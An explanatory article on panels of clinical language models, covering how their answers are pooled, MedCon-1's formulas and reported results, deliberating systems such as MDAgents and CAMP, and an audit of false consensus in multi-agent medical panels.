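# Panels of specialist language models in clinical diagnosis, and their disagreement as a safety signal

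## What a panel of clinical language models is

A panel of clinical language models is a diagnostic system that gives one patient's case to several language models, or to several copies of the same model, and combines their answers. A language model is a program that predicts the next words in a text, using statistical patterns from a large collection of writing. Given a written description of a patient, it can produce a ranked list of likely diagnoses with reasons for each. Researchers have built these panels since about 2023 and tested them mainly on exam questions and written cases, rarely on patients.

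Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with breathlessness and chest pain. Three models receive the same notes. Two return pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, and one returns pneumonia. The two conditions have overlapping symptoms, but doctors treat embolism with blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, and usually treat pneumonia with antibiotics. With a majority vote, the doctor would see only the embolism diagnosis.

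A two-to-one split could mean that the notes are ambiguous and the patient needs a scan before anyone commits to a diagnosis. It could also mean that the dissenting model is the weakest of the three, or that the two models in the majority share a mistake. The doctor can't distinguish these situations from the count alone, and would first need to know what the models are and how they differ.

### Three senses of "specialist"

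Developers often call the members of a panel specialists, but they use the word for quite different things. One is a general model that developers have trained further on medical text, which changes its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. HuatuoGPT and MedLLaMA are examples. The extra training has helped less than one might expect. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) noted that GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, could beat the medically tuned Med-PaLM once researchers had refined GPT-4's instructions. *TAGS* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes medical models as strong on questions like those in their training data but poor at adapting to unfamiliar ones. Both judgments concern models that are now old.

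A cheaper way to get a specialist model is to prompt an existing model to answer as one. Wu and colleagues first have a model name the specialty that best fits a question, such as cardiology. They then instruct the same model, without changing its parameters, to answer as a specialist in that field and separately as a generalist. Kim and colleagues assign roles to models to imitate a hospital. A moderator grades each case as low, moderate or high in complexity, and a "recruiter" then brings in a single primary care doctor, a multidisciplinary team, or a series of teams that write reports for one another. GPT-4 filled every role on nine of their ten benchmarks.

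The word can also mean a model from a different maker, chosen to cover a field or just to add another view. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI on 2,133 written cases. Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), an interview with the researcher Farhad Abtahi, describes a demonstrator with more than 30 models from various sources.

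These choices matter because a second opinion is worth most when it is independent, meaning that an error in one opinion doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. Roles do badly by that standard because an instruction to act as a cardiologist can change which parts of a model's knowledge end up in the answer, but it adds no knowledge. If training left the model with a wrong idea of how clots present, the cardiologist, the lung specialist and the generalist all share it. Two votes for embolism from two roles of one model may therefore amount to one opinion counted twice. Models with extra medical training fall somewhere between roles and full independence, since two of them may be built on the same base model and inherit its errors.

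Abtahi makes this objection to MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one model takes several roles, and argues for using models built by different teams on different data. In the Karolinska Institutet demonstrator, a model with training data from the Eastern Mediterranean flagged a genetic condition that all the others missed. This illustrates the argument, but it is only one case, and the cases were synthetic. Using models from different makers also doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. Zöller and colleagues found that their five models shared a top diagnosis with each other more often than with physicians, and that the gap was especially wide when both answers were wrong.

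### The medical practices that panels imitate

Doctors pooled opinions long before language models existed, and researchers have studied some of the ways they do it. The simplest is the second opinion. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 observational studies of patients who had sought one. In the studies that compared diagnoses, the second doctor confirmed the original in 50% to 57% of cases, clarified it in 17% and changed it in 13% to 15%. Many of these patients already doubted their first doctor, so the rates probably overstate how often two doctors would differ on an ordinary patient. The rates also don't show which doctor was right.

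For cancer, hospitals use a more elaborate arrangement called a multidisciplinary meeting, or tumour board, in which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists discuss a case together and recommend a treatment. This is the practice that role-playing panels copy most openly, and it is standard in many countries. But Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, drew on 85 primary studies and concluded that researchers have still not properly evaluated how the meetings affect patients, partly because suitable comparison groups are rare. In one of the studies, more than a third of cases had to be discussed again because patient information was incomplete.

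The closest and best-measured precedent is double reading of mammograms, in which two people examine the same breast X-ray and someone arbitrates if they differ. In England, the screening programme's guidance, *Breast screening*, requires two readers and lets each service settle disagreements through a third reader or a small group. A second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, across 99,013 screening examinations, the second reader's extra recalls led to the detection of 82 more cancers and to 530 more false positives.

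Screening registries also record what happened to the women afterwards, so researchers can check how useful disagreement between readers was as a warning. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway. Two radiologists scored each mammogram separately, and any suspicion from either sent it to a consensus meeting. Disagreements were worth reviewing, since 697 of the 3,024 cancers that screening found (23%) had been flagged by only one reader.

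Disagreement remained informative even when the meeting decided against recalling the woman. Doctors found cancer within two years, before the next screening round, in about 3.9 per 1,000 of these women, compared with about 1.7 per 1,000 of those whom both readers had cleared. But both readers had cleared some 437,000 women and the meeting had dismissed only about 30,000, so most of these "interval" cancers, 735 of 911, followed two negative readings. Many were probably invisible at the time, since reviewers who return to earlier images knowing the outcome can see only 20% to 25% of interval cancers. Still, a procedure that reacts to disagreement could not have caught any of the 735. According to the English guidance, arbitrators likewise can reduce unnecessary recalls but can't add to the cancers that the readers have spotted.

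A Swedish trial, MASAI, has since tested whether every mammogram needs two readers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a procedure in which software scored each mammogram for risk and sent it to one reader or two. The software cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a result that HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading* (2026) describes as noninferior, meaning no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The software reads images and is not a panel of language models, but the trial enrolled real patients and followed them up, and few studies of panels have done either.

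### What pooling does for physicians

Mammogram readers choose between recall and no recall, but general diagnosis has thousands of possible answers. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, tested pooling in general diagnosis with 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students post and solve cases. Each participant worked alone and submitted a ranked list of diagnoses. The researchers merged the lists by a fixed rule that gave higher-ranked diagnoses more weight, and they counted a case as solved if the right diagnosis was in the top three.

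Individuals solved 62.5% of the cases. Groups of two did 12.5 percentage points better, and groups of nine reached 85.6%. Groups also did better on each of the common presentations that the researchers checked separately, including chest pain (380 cases) and shortness of breath (90). Individual specialists scored 66.3% on 166 cases from their own fields. On the same cases, pairs of doctors and students from outside the field scored 77.7%, and groups of nine scored 85.5%. If the same holds for language models, a panel may gain more from additional independent answers than from matching each member to an organ. It is far from certain that the same holds, because the study tested people with separate educations, nearly 80% of them trainees, on cases written for teaching.

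Barnett and colleagues compared groups with the average individual. A hospital that can identify its best diagnostician, or its best model, needs to know whether a group beats that one. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, using existing data on breast and skin cancer. The data included more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, according to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the work. Groups beat their best member only when the members were about equally accurate, and did worse than the best doctor alone when skill varied too much. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern in images of the lower spine, although groups did reliably beat the average reader. So if the model that returned pneumonia is much the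 strongest of the three, the majority vote for embolism may be less reliable than that model's answer alone.

### Two claims, and how to score them

People who argue for panels often claim both that a panel is right more often than a single model and that disagreement within the panel shows which of its answers are likely to be wrong, so that a clinician can check those cases. Either claim can be true without the other, as an invented example shows. Five models each diagnose the same ten cases, and the panel returns the majority's diagnosis.

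| Vote | Cases | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the panel answers everything, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. If it passes cases with 3-to-2 votes to a clinician, coverage drops to 80% and two of the eight remaining answers are wrong, so selective risk is 25%. If it answers only when all five models agree, coverage is 60% and selective risk is one in six, about 17%. The vote count can't be used to lower the risk further, because the last wrong answer is unanimous.

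Both numbers depend on where the designer sets the cutoff. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) scores the signal across all cutoffs. It is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer as safer than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The signal here is the number of dissenting models. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The right answer had fewer dissenters in 11 pairs and more in 3, and the other 7 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 14.5 out of 21, or 0.69.

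If the best of the five models also gets seven of the ten cases right on its own, the panel has added no accuracy, but its votes still help to find the errors. A different panel might get nine cases right where its best member gets seven, with one unanimous error and some dissent on four of the nine right answers. This panel is more accurate than any of its members, but its disagreement predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.28, which is worse than guessing. A doctor who reviewed only the split votes would check four correct diagnoses and miss the wrong one.

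Researchers test both claims mostly on a handful of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers:

- MedQA has multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, including the American one.
- MedMCQA takes multiple-choice questions from Indian medical exams, across 21 subjects.
- MedXpertQA is a harder, expert-level set, with separate parts for reasoning and for understanding.
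- RareBench tests the diagnosis of rare diseases.
- DiagnosisArena asks for diagnoses of difficult cases from reports in medical journals.
- The *New England Journal of Medicine* case records are detailed accounts of puzzling real patients, each with a final diagnosis.

Tests drawn from the same benchmark can differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of a set of strong models had answered correctly, and GPT-4o got 32 of 100 such MedQA questions right. Kim and colleagues didn't filter questions this way, and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 75% on MedQA in their tests.

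## How separate expert answers are pooled

In the simplest panels, each model works through the case alone, and a fixed rule combines the separate answers into one. Sully AI, which sells AI software for healthcare, built its Consensus Mechanism (MedCon-1) on this plan and added a last step in which another model reads all the answers and decides. *Second Opinion Matters* (Kumthekar, Tilley and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for each stage, so readers can follow a set of opinions through the whole system.

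For the patient with breathlessness and chest pain, a triage model reads the notes, identifies the kind of task (such as diagnosis or choice of treatment) and names the relevant medical specialties. A separate model then answers for each specialty, with its reasoning and a probability for every option. One formula merges these probabilities, and another gives more weight to options that several specialists ranked highly. The final model receives the specialists' reasoning and the merged probabilities and produces the panel's answer. Kumthekar and colleagues describe the specialists as distinct, publicly available models but don't name the ones they tested.

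### Votes, averages and log pools

Suppose that three specialists have considered three possible diagnoses and returned the probabilities below. The numbers are invented, and each specialist counts equally.

| | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Specialist B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Specialist C | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | 0 votes |
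| Linear average | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Log pool | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

A majority vote uses only each specialist's first choice:

Votes(X) = the number of specialists whose most probable diagnosis is X

The panel returns the diagnosis with the most votes. Voting works even with models that give no probabilities, and some developers use it alone. ICT&Health's *Seven-AI voting system reduces medical hallucinations* describes seven open-source models that translate patients' everyday descriptions of symptoms into standard medical terms and then vote. In more than 10,000 experiments, at least four of the seven agreed on about 77% of the outputs.

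A vote does not reflect how sure each specialist is. If A and B had been almost undecided, giving embolism 0.51 and pneumonia 0.49, the vote would still be two to one for embolism. But because C strongly favours pneumonia, averaging the probabilities would put pneumonia well ahead.

The linear average, or linear pool, multiplies each specialist's probability by a weight and adds the results. The weights sum to one, so with three equal specialists each weight is a third:

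P(X) = w₁p₁(X) + w₂p₂(X) + … + wₙpₙ(X)

For embolism this gives (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.12) ÷ 3, or about 0.47.

MedCon-1 uses a weighted log opinion pool instead, a method that the statisticians Christian Genest and James Zidek covered in a review in 1986. It multiplies the probabilities where the linear pool adds them, with the weights as exponents:

P(X) = p₁(X)^w₁ × p₂(X)^w₂ × … × pₙ(X)^wₙ ÷ Z

Z is the sum of these products over all diagnoses, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. The name comes from the usual way of computing the pool, by adding weighted logarithms. With equal weights, the product for embolism is the cube root of 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.12, about 0.369. The products for pneumonia and heart failure are 0.252 and 0.134. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.755, gives 0.49 for embolism, 0.33 for pneumonia and 0.18 for heart failure.

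Here the two pools nearly agree, but their results differ more when one specialist nearly rules out a diagnosis. Suppose C lowers its probability for embolism from 0.12 to 0.001 and adds the difference to pneumonia. The linear average for embolism falls from 0.47 to 0.43, and embolism still ranks first. In the log pool, embolism falls from 0.49 to 0.16, behind pneumonia (0.56) and heart failure (0.28), although two of the three specialists still rank it first. If C had assigned embolism a probability of zero, the product would be zero regardless of the probabilities A and B assigned.

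That sensitivity helps when the dissenting specialist has good grounds, such as a clear scan that the others overlooked. It is dangerous when a model carelessly assigns a tiny probability to a correct diagnosis, such as an embolism, because missing it can kill the patient. A designer can limit the damage by setting a minimum probability for every option, but Kumthekar and colleagues don't mention one.

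Neither pooling rule raises the probability of a diagnosis when specialists agree on it. If all three give embolism 0.70 and the other two diagnoses 0.15 each, both rules return 0.70 for embolism. If the specialists had reached that figure from independent evidence, and the three diagnoses were equally common beforehand, the combined probability would be about 0.98. Keeping it at 0.70 wastes information if the specialists are independent, but is safer if they are copies of one base model.

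### How MedCon-1 boosts and rescales the probabilities

After the log pool, MedCon-1 applies what Kumthekar and colleagues call cascade boosting. The system gives each diagnosis 1 point for every first place in the specialists' lists, 0.5 for every second place, 0.25 for every third, and so on. It multiplies the diagnosis's total by an adjustable number, λ (lambda), and adds the result to its pooled probability. This is meant to lift diagnoses that many specialists consider plausible even when few put them first.

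In the example, embolism has two first places and one second place, for a total of 2.5. Pneumonia has one first, one second and one third place (1.75), and heart failure has one second place and two third places (1.0). The boost favours embolism, as the log pool did.

The boosted scores no longer add up to one, so MedCon-1 passes them through a softmax. This function raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Softmax is suited to turning logarithms back into probabilities, as the log pool has already done. Its second use is harder to justify because the scores now contain ordinary probabilities. These lie between 0 and 1, so without a boost the largest result can be at most 2.718 times the smallest, and the differences shrink. With λ at zero, the pooled values of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 become 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28. Heart failure, which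 no specialist put above 0.30, rises to nearly one in three.

The formula is probably not a misprint, since Sully AI's product documentation, *Consensus Framework*, also contains it. The flattening gets worse with more options. MedXpertQA questions have about ten options each, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. If every specialist were completely certain of the same option, the unboosted formula would give that option 23%.

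A large boost pushes the numbers the other way. With λ at 1, embolism in the example gets 0.64, and with λ at 3 it gets 0.91. The specialists' opinions are identical in all these calculations. Kumthekar and colleagues don't report the λ they used or the specialists' weights.

Sully AI presents the output as a guide to how far a clinician should trust an answer. In *The Consensus Mechanism*, a white paper on the company's site, Kumthekar and Patel (2025) call it a "calibrated distribution". A system is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The formulas alone do not produce calibration. A developer would have to choose λ by comparing the output with correct answers, then check the choice on new cases.

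Kumthekar and colleagues plot confidence against accuracy and report good calibration between 0.7 and 1.0. Without the boost, the formula can't produce confidences that high on questions with four or more options, so they must depend on the unreported boost or come from another step, such as the final model's own text. Until someone publishes the missing details, clinicians shouldn't take an output of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being right.

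The specialists' own probabilities may also be unreliable. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) describe the confidence that language models write in their answers as poorly calibrated and of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. They tested newer models that return a probability for each option directly, without generating text, on 179,111 cases from public datasets. Confidence typically differed from accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points on text tasks and 11 to 17 on medical images. A panel could pool these probabilities instead, but the models were 3 to 5 points less accurate than text-generating models from the same families.

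### Merging ranked lists of diagnoses

Exam questions list the possible diagnoses, but a doctor with a real patient has to think of them. Models asked an open question return lists of diagnoses in their own words, often without probabilities. One may write "pulmonary embolism", another "PE" and a third "acute pulmonary embolus". A program that treated these as three diagnoses would split the votes for a single condition.

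Barabucci, Shia and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy*, showed a simple way to merge such lists. They took 200 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project set that Barnett and colleagues had used with doctors, and asked four general models (OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and Cohere's Command) for up to five ranked diagnoses each. A program stripped filler words and punctuation from the diagnosis names and merged synonyms. It then scored each diagnosis 1/r, where r is its rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third), added the scores across models and kept the five highest-scoring diagnoses.

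Applied to the three specialists above, this rule gives embolism 2.5, pneumonia 1.83 and heart failure 1.17. MedCon-1's boost is similar but drops off faster after second place. Both rules reward broad support, so a diagnosis can win even if no model ranks it first. If three models each rank a different disease first but all rank embolism second, embolism scores 1.5 and each of the others scores 1.

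Barabucci and colleagues counted a case as solved if the right diagnosis was anywhere in the final list of five. Single models solved 59.0% of cases on average, and groups of three solved 75.3%. This comparison overstates the benefit of pooling, because the single-model average includes Command, which solved only 39.5%. GPT-4 alone solved 72.0%. The best trio (GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Command) solved 79.0%, or 14 more of the 200 cases than GPT-4, and all four models together solved 78.0%. The best trio's score is probably partly luck, since the researchers tried every combination. A hospital without GPT-4 could still have come close to its score by pooling the other three models, which together solved 70.0%.

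Adding a weak model did little harm. Adding Command, the weak model, to PaLM 2 lowered the score from 66.0% to 64.5%, but adding it to GPT-4 raised the score from 72.0% to 73.5%. Barabucci and colleagues suggest that plausible diagnoses recur across models, while invented ones tend to appear in only one list and so receive few points. This explanation holds only if the models make different mistakes.

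Later researchers automated the matching of names and gave more weight to better models. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, linked doctors' free-text answers to SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives every name for a condition the same code. Zöller and colleagues extended the method to language models. Word-for-word matching, after some clean-up, found a code for 78% of the models' diagnoses. For the rest, a program picked the entry closest in meaning. When tested on diagnoses that word matching had already coded, the program chose the same code 99.4% of the time, though those diagnoses were presumably easier.

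Zöller and colleagues also multiplied each 1/r score by a weight for the model that gave it. Every model started with a weight of 1 and gained more from a correct answer when the others were wrong. In a group of five, the only model to find the diagnosis gained 0.8, and no model gained anything if all five found it. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, where these weights usually performed better than equal weights. A hospital would need its own record of past cases with confirmed diagnoses to set weights this way.

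With these weights, the five models together included the right diagnosis in their top five more often than any one of them did alone, but they ranked it first only as often as the best single model. Pooling therefore looks more useful for producing a shortlist for a doctor to check than for choosing a single answer, at least with 2024 models.

### How well MedCon-1 performed

Kumthekar and colleagues tested MedCon-1 on 500 randomly chosen questions from each of three exam benchmarks. They also tested it on 500 synthetic patients from DDX+, a dataset in which each patient is a list of answers to questions about symptoms and history. They mainly compared it with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, at its high-effort setting.

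| Test | MedCon-1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| MedQA | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| MedMCQA | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| DDX+, right diagnosis ranked first | 52.0% | 45.2% |

On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the exams, MedCon-1 did best on diagnosis questions, with 66% against 53% for o3, but scored lower than o3 in basic science, with 52% against 60%. MedCon-1 ranked the right option among its top three in 89% of the questions, compared with 74% for o3. On DDX+, its full lists also matched the reference lists better, although only about a third of the diagnoses it listed were correct. Another language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether differently worded diagnoses meant the same thing.

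The published figures are not fully consistent. The paper's abstract gives MedCon-1's lead over o3 as 3.4 points on MedQA and 9.1 on MedMCQA, but the results table implies 4.6 and 2.7. On MedXpertQA, o3's scores for the three kinds of question would average about 56%, not the published 53%, which would cut MedCon-1's lead from eight points to about five.

The largest problem is in the MedMCQA column, where the scores for o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are identical to those models' scores on the second part of MedQA, so someone may have copied the wrong numbers. A table in Kumthekar and Patel's white paper gives 91.4% for MedCon-1 and 82.3% for o3, which would explain the 9.1 points, but they repeat the 94.2% in the text. The lower figure for o3 is easier to believe, because GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, got 86.6% on MedMCQA in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish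 Medical Question Answering* (2026).

These look like editing mistakes, and the panel is ahead in every version. Still, all nine authors work for Sully AI, which had a product to sell. Product Hunt's *SullyAI* (2025), a launch page dated 11 July, advertises the system as "10x clinical diagnosis", but on the synthetic patients MedCon-1 put the right diagnosis first about 1.15 times as often as o3.

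The cause of the lead is also unclear. With four specialists, MedCon-1 makes six calls to language models for each question, while o3 answered once. Kumthekar and colleagues didn't test whether a vote among six o3 answers would have closed the gap. They also didn't run an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see what each contributes. The log pool may be no better than a plain vote, or most of the lead may come from the final model reading six pages of reasoning before it answers.

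Such tests are feasible. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (2025) describes a role-playing panel for cancer care and reports that a structured measure of agreement gave 3.0% higher accuracy on medical benchmarks than simple voting. It also reports that specialist roles gave 4.8% higher accuracy than generic ones. That panel works differently from MedCon-1, so its results can't replace the missing tests.

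Single models have since passed MedCon-1's best-known score. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives 78.2% for Gemini 3 Pro on the text part of MedXpertQA, with one attempt per question. A version of MedCon-1 with current models might do better still, since developers can swap in new ones. Kumthekar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the system in a clinic, and that consulting several models makes it slow and relatively expensive.

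### What the final model can discard

Pooling preserves each specialist model's original answer, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. Each model answers without access to the others' answers, whereas models that discuss a case may change their first answers in response to one another. The system can store the separate answers, show them to a clinician, or use them to calculate how divided the panel was.

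MedCon-1 keeps all this information until the final model turns it into one answer. Kumthekar and colleagues defend that step by arguing that a formula can't judge reasons. One specialist may give a compelling argument for an uncommon diagnosis while the others lean only weakly towards the usual one, and a model that reads the arguments can choose the minority diagnosis. But it can also reject a correct majority, and any misconception it has affects every case. Kumthekar and colleagues don't report how often the final model overruled the pooled probabilities, or how often it was right to do so.

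They publish one complete case, a treatment question from MedXpertQA. A 56-year-old man on dialysis has a swollen, painful leg four days after brain surgery, almost certainly because of a clot that could travel to his lungs. The haematologist and the infectious disease specialist recommended a filter in the large vein below the heart, which catches clots without thinning the blood. The nephrologist recommended unfractionated heparin, a blood thinner that doctors can reverse quickly. The vascular surgeon chose low molecular weight heparin, partly because it was supposedly safe in kidney disease. The other three had all warned that the kidneys clear this drug and that it was a poor or dangerous choice for him.

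The final model correctly chose the filter. Its summary lists the two blood thinners as less likely options, with 30% for unfractionated heparin and under 10% for the other, and explains the risks of each. It doesn't mention that the panel had split two to one to one, or that half of the specialists wanted to thin the blood of a man who had just had brain surgery. It also omits the contradiction about kidney disease, which a doctor could have checked in a minute. Only the infectious disease specialist's published answer gives a probability for every option, so it isn't clear what the system pooled for the other three specialists.

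MEDLEY, the framework behind the demonstrator at Karolinska Institutet, instead shows clinicians the consensus diagnosis by default, with a short indication of how uncertain it is, because too much information at once can make decisions worse. Clinicians can also ask to see the minority diagnoses. MedCon-1 could offer the same option without running any more models, since its specialists have already written their answers by the time the final model reads them.

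## How panels discuss a case, and how discussion hides dissent

MedCon-1's specialists never read each other's answers, so the system can lose a dissenting opinion only at the last step, when one model writes the final answer. In panels that deliberate, members read one another's answers and may change their own. Developers hope that a member will correct a wrong first answer when another points to a finding it missed. But a member can also give up a right answer because the others disagree, and a clinician who sees only the final votes would then see agreement.

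### A discussion, step by step

In MDAgents, the 2024 system from Kim and colleagues, a moderator first rates the complexity of each case. A single model handles any case rated low, so those cases can't produce disagreement. A patient whose breathlessness looks like a simple chest infection would get one opinion, and nobody would learn that a second model might have suspected a blood clot.

If the moderator instead gives the patient with breathlessness and chest pain a moderate rating, the recruiter brings in a cardiologist, a lung specialist and an infectious disease specialist, and each gives an opening answer. In every round, each member chooses whether to take part and whom to address, and the participants exchange messages for a fixed number of turns. The system then compares the members' opinions. If they differ, the moderator reads the discussion and writes feedback to each member,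 and a new round starts in which everyone can read the earlier conversation.

The discussion ends when the members' opinions match, when the members decline to continue, or when they reach the maximum number of rounds. A decision-making model then reads the conversation and gives the answer. In highly complex cases it reads the teams' reports instead, so it sees an objection raised within a team only if that team's report includes it.

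Kim and colleagues also tracked how opinions changed, using 30 cases per dataset and an older Google model, Gemini Pro. They measured entropy, which is zero when all members give the same answer and grows as the answers spread out. Entropy fell over the rounds for text, images and video. They took this as a sign that members integrate information from one another, but entropy would also fall if members simply copied the most common answer.

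### The rules that end a discussion

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran MDAgents and five other systems on the same questions. The systems differ in how they end a discussion and in which agents decide the final answer.

| System | When it stops | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MDAgents | Members agree, don't want to continue, or reach the round limit | A decision-making model |
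| MedAgents | Members accept a summary of their opinions, or reach the round limit | A decision-making model |
| ColaCare | All members accept a summary of their opinions, or reach the round limit | A decision-making model |
| MAC | A supervising model decides that the members agree | The supervising model |
| ReConcile | Members have finished their rounds of reading and revising | A vote weighted by confidence |
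| HealthcareAgent | Safety reviewers have checked a first analysis once | A decision-making model |

In the first four systems, discussion can end as soon as the members agree. None of these rules requires a member to recheck the notes or the scan first. Agreement tends to come quickly. The logs of Zhu and colleagues contain 4,802 summaries from first rounds, 310 from second and 96 from third, so more than nine in ten of these discussions ended after one round.

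When members still disagree at the round limit, another model has to choose the final answer. That answer may be a good one, but it looks like any other unless the system also shows that the panel was split.

### A panel that treats split votes differently

In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) designed a system called CAMP that doesn't settle splits by counting votes. One model plays the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for a patient. It reads the hospital notes and a list of possible diagnoses, and provisionally accepts or rejects each diagnosis. It then recruits three specialists for the case and tells each which findings to focus on. For a man who had become unsteady on his feet, for example, it might recruit a neurologist and tell it to examine his walk and an artery missing from his scan.

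The specialists don't see each other's answers. Each one votes to keep or refuse every diagnosis on the list, or stays neutral if the evidence is insufficient or the diagnosis lies outside its field. It also quotes evidence from the notes, gives a reason and states its confidence. CAMP then handles each diagnosis according to the pattern of votes:

| Votes from the three specialists | What CAMP does |
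|---|---|
| At least two keep, none refuse | Accepts the diagnosis |
| At least two refuse, none keep | Rejects the diagnosis |
| At least two neutral, and no conflict | Uses the attending physician's provisional judgement |
| At least one keep and one refuse | The attending physician reads the arguments and decides |

In one case, the list of possible diagnoses included mastitis, an inflammation of the breast. Two specialists rejected it because the patient had no signs of inflammation in the rest of the body and imaging showed no abscess or mass. The infectious disease specialist kept it because the breast was red and swollen. The attending physician accepted the diagnosis, reasoning that an abscess or fever would appear only later in the illness. The diagnosis was correct, but a majority vote would have excluded it.

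The attending physician doesn't always decide on the arguments alone, because it also sees each specialist's title and stated confidence. The unsteady man had been drinking vodka. A neurologist and an addiction specialist attributed his gait to alcohol, while a vascular surgeon blamed the blocked artery. The attending physician correctly sided with the first two, partly because of the timing of the drinks. But it also cited the surgeon's low confidence of 0.6, although the neurologist's was only 0.7. Models' written confidence tends to be badly calibrated, so it is a poor basis for choosing between arguments.

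Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 records written at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The records describe real patients, but the task was artificial because the researchers hid the discharge diagnoses and asked the models to pick the one to three correct ones from a list of 6 to 12. They scored the answers with macro F1, which rises when a system finds correct diagnoses and falls when it adds wrong ones. A perfect score is 100.

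| Base model | One model alone | Majority vote | Devil's advocate | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.68 | 85.84 | 83.06 | 87.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.78 | 74.00 | 75.56 | 82.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.12 | 78.17 | 85.56 | 85.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.95 | not tested | not tested | 91.31 |

CAMP outscored a single model with all four base models, but its lead ranged from 8.8 points with Llama to 1.4 with GPT-5.4, by far the strongest of the four. Lu and colleagues write that CAMP always ranked in the top two, but it came third with Gemma because MedAgents scored higher, at 85.34. With Llama, a majority vote among copies of the model given identical instructions came within 1.7 points of CAMP while processing about 40% as much text.

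The researchers support the arbitration step with individual cases like the mastitis one. They don't compare it with a simple vote by the same three specialists, so they don't show whether reading the arguments helps on average. Still, like MedCon-1, CAMP keeps the specialists' original split on record, whatever the attending physician decides.

### An audit of 14,400 discussions

Most evaluations of panels check only whether the final answer is right. Zhu and colleagues examined how panels reached their answers, using a method they call MedAgentAudit. They first posted the study in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. They tested the six systems on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, with each of four base models, for a total of 14,400 runs. In each run, the same base model played every panel member.

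Three of the benchmarks use text: MedQA, MedXpertQA and PubMedQA, which consists of questions about research abstracts. The other three (PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE) contain questions about tissue images and scans. All the evidence therefore comes from benchmark questions rather than from patients under care.

The researchers first listed the ways a discussion can go wrong. They collected 3,600 discussion logs and had GPT-5.2 describe the errors in 720 of them, and two clinical experts then merged the descriptions into ten types of failure. To check the list, two experts separately labelled another 360 logs (330 according to a supplementary table) and found no failures missing from it. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

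The researchers used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to audit the 14,400 discussions because there were too many to read by hand. The auditor read each discussion at fixed points and reported whether a given failure had occurred, without affecting the panel. To test it, the researchers selected 20 steps it had flagged and 20 it had not for each type of failure. Three clinical experts judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and their majority vote decided whether the failure had occurred.

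| Failure | Share of cases | Flags that experts confirmed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A member invents or misreads a finding | 16.63% | 13 |
| A member ignores the image or the question | 4.59% | 17 |
| The system recruits the wrong specialty | 22.71% | 19 |
| A member shows no specialist reasoning | 42.73% | 12 |
| A member repeats earlier views and adds nothing | 98.42% | 17 |
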